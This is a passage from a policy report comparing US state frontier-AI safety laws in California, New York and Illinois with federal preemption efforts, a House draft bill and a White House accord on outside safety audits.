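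Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, although it still covers only very large models, the feature he had criticized most. The weight of the vetoed bill's duties and the industry's opposition therefore probably mattered more to the veto than the computing threshold did. SB 53 also has a revenue threshold that excludes smaller companies from the main duties. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing models use, listed only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, according to CSIS. The true number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish these figures.

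Legislators weakened SB 53 in its last months. In July 2025 they added a duty to use outside assessors, as the expert report had advised, but they removed it by September. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in the July version to $500 million in the final one. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks and still comply. That is largely correct, although a company that weakens its plan must publish its reasons within 30 days and may not mislead the public about following it.

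California's legislature cited companies' voluntary practice as a reason for a binding rule. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety plans, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The White House commitments and the promises that 20 companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 partly influenced those plans. California wrote the practice into law without setting a minimum standard for it.

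SB 53 also allows federal guidance to replace California's rule for reporting incidents, but not to weaken it much. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A company may choose to follow that document instead, but it then breaks state law if it doesn't meet the document's standards. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer qualifies.

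### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also became much less strict before it was enacted. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Like SB 1047, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but it also covered some much cheaper models that developers had "distilled", or trained on a larger model's output. CSIS thinks legislators added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a strong and cheap Chinese model released in January 2025. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

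Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amended act drops the ban on risky releases and the rules on distilled models, adopts California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's. It no longer includes the outside audit requirement or the whistleblower protections from an early version.

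### Illinois restores the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of it follows the California and New York laws. Its main addition is that every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The act also sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of the audit report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

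| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; some modified models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
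| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ); faster if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
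| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Accounts of the Illinois law differ on the deadline for reporting ordinary incidents. CSIS gives 15 days, as in California, and the news summary site Particle News gives 72 hours, as in New York. Illinois is stricter than California mainly in its audit requirement. Both the Illinois law and California's SB 53 require an anonymous channel for worried employees, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as going beyond California's approach.

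The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The audit addresses the complaint that nobody verifies companies' claims about their safety work, but it does not set a minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

Legislators in California and New York had tried and failed to keep an outside check in their laws. Illinois may have succeeded because some of the largest companies stopped resisting. Particle News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear auditing standards and the effect on open-source developers. The bill passed almost unanimously. Illinois legislators also wanted the states to set a national standard. They estimated that California, New York and Illinois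 make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism" in June 2026, in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI had its own reason to favor this approach, because a strict state law costs a large company less if it is likely to become the only one the company must follow.

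### Federal documents and the timing of each change

SB 1047 has the clearest link to federal policy. It used the threshold from Biden's order and turned several White House commitments, such as outside checks and security, into duties. As with the opioid guideline, legislators took voluntary federal material and made it stricter.

No federal document clearly explains why the laws are lighter. California removed the requirement for outside assessments from SB 53 between July and September 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. The timing is consistent with federal influence, but the law credits the state's own expert report, and CSIS connects the removal to industry opposition.

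In New York, Hochul agreed to the cuts in the same month that Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The order could have given her more leverage with the legislature. But the amended act closely follows California's law, which a governor trying to please the White House would probably not have chosen as a model. Newsom had offered SB 53 to other states as a blueprint, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and industry preferred it to the original RAISE Act.

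In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws, but within a few months Illinois passed the country's strictest law on frontier AI developers.

Federal officials had also become more worried by then. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said the administration might require companies to prove such models safe before release. The order Trump signed in June only set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government early access to their models. Concern about Mythos may also have helped the Illinois bill, in which case state and federal officials were reacting to the same event. But legislators in Illinois and Michigan had proposed mandatory audits by November 2025, before the model was publicly known.

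So far, states have had little to copy into law from the federal vetting process because its framework is not public. Forlini (2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that chose to take part.

According to CSIS, these laws are similar because the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups advised on all of them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, coauthored the California report and helped lead work on the EU's code of practice for AI models. This overlap makes it harder to attribute a change to any single document.

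### State bills after the December 2025 order

Legislators kept introducing AI bills after the executive order. By March 2026, a broad count of AI-related bills had reached 1,561 in 45 states. In June, Justine Gluck, policy director at the think tank FPF, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more bills than in 2025. A much narrower FPF count, cited in the DC Journal, found that legislators in 42 states introduced 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted more than 100 AI laws adopted in 38 states in the first half of that year, according to Built In. The two 2025 counts use different definitions, so they can't be used to calculate the share of bills that passed.

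More bills do not necessarily mean more laws. Legislators in Utah and Louisiana introduced many bills that they later dropped, and the total might have been higher without the order. But the increase rules out a general retreat by the states. In 2026, both Republican-led and Democratic-led states passed laws on how chatbots interact with users, especially children, a subject the White House had said it would leave alone.

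Sponsors reacted differently to federal pressure. Louisiana legislators cited the broadband money when they withdrew their bills. Asked about Trump's threat, Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, told the AP, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." Wiener compared the campaign for preemption to a zombie film because "it keeps coming back," according to The New Republic. Edly-Allen and Wiener both represent states where opposing Trump is popular, and unlike Utah's Senate majority leader, neither had received a White House memo about a pending bill.

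Broad AI bills largely disappeared. The AP reports that legislators backed away from such proposals, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry. Colorado's replacement of its 2024 law fits this pattern. CSIS finds that none of the newer frontier AI bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The newer bills also omit its rules for computing clusters.

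Most of this retreat began before the order. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Texas narrowed its broad bill in the first half of 2025, and Colorado had already postponed its law once. The order may have discouraged legislators from trying again, but by then they had learned from the veto and the lobbying what a governor would sign.

### The March 2026 framework and the House draft

The White House released its recommendations for a federal AI law in March 2026. According to CSIS, the short document has seven parts, including a request that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state laws and sections on children, intellectual property and free speech. KPMG (2026) tells clients that state AI laws might be "challenged/preempted" under the recommendations or the December order, but neither document preempts state law by itself.

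In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further by releasing a discussion draft of the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use one (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the three state laws on frontier AI, and state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards.

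The draft takes much of its content from the states. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold, definition of catastrophic risk and kind of public safety plan, and it also covers auditing. Its penalties are heavier, at up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Supporters of state laws objected to preemption more than to the federal duties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, its preemption of state law would make it harmful overall.

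The argument depends on how fast the technology changes. If the federal rules are still adequate after three years, companies gain a single set of rules and the public loses little. If a new danger appears in the first year, states would have to wait for Congress, which had not passed a general AI safety law despite years of debate. New York and Illinois both built on an earlier state's law within a year, and the draft would stop states from doing this.

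### The Accord and the case for state audits

In late September 2026 Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

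The White House is therefore asking for something close to what Illinois requires, a year before the Illinois duty begins. Companies could now tell other legislatures that a state audit law would only duplicate what they already do, and a legislator with little time might accept that. The Accord could also lead to preemption. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding, and a binding federal rule could prevent states from requiring more.

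But a voluntary audit lacks much of what makes the Illinois law useful. The law covers every developer above its thresholds, whether or not it signed the Accord, and the state attorney general can seek penalties. If a signer abandoned its audits, the FTC might treat the broken promise as deception, but that case would be harder to bring than one under the Illinois law. Experience with driverless cars is not encouraging. By 2019, most companies with a California testing permit had not sent NHTSA a voluntary safety assessment.

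The Accord also makes the Illinois law easier to defend. Opponents had complained that auditing standards did not exist, and six of the largest companies will now have to develop some. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, notes that the law's 2028 start date gives time to develop auditing expertise. Auditors who work under the Accord in 2027 will gain some of it. A company that already pays for an outside audit would also lose less from a law that requires one. California reasoned the same way in SB 53, citing voluntary safety plans as grounds for making them compulsory.

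*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports the shared core of the three state laws. Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, states should first find out what companies do and only later decide which practices to require.

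So far the Accord has probably done more to bring federal practice closer to Illinois's than to weaken the case for state audits. It is too recent to have affected much state lawmaking, since most legislatures do not meet between October and December. Michigan's HB 4668, which Republican Sarah Lightner introduced in 2025, would require audits. If its supporters drop that requirement and cite the Accord as their reason, that would be much better evidence that voluntary federal action can weaken a state rule.
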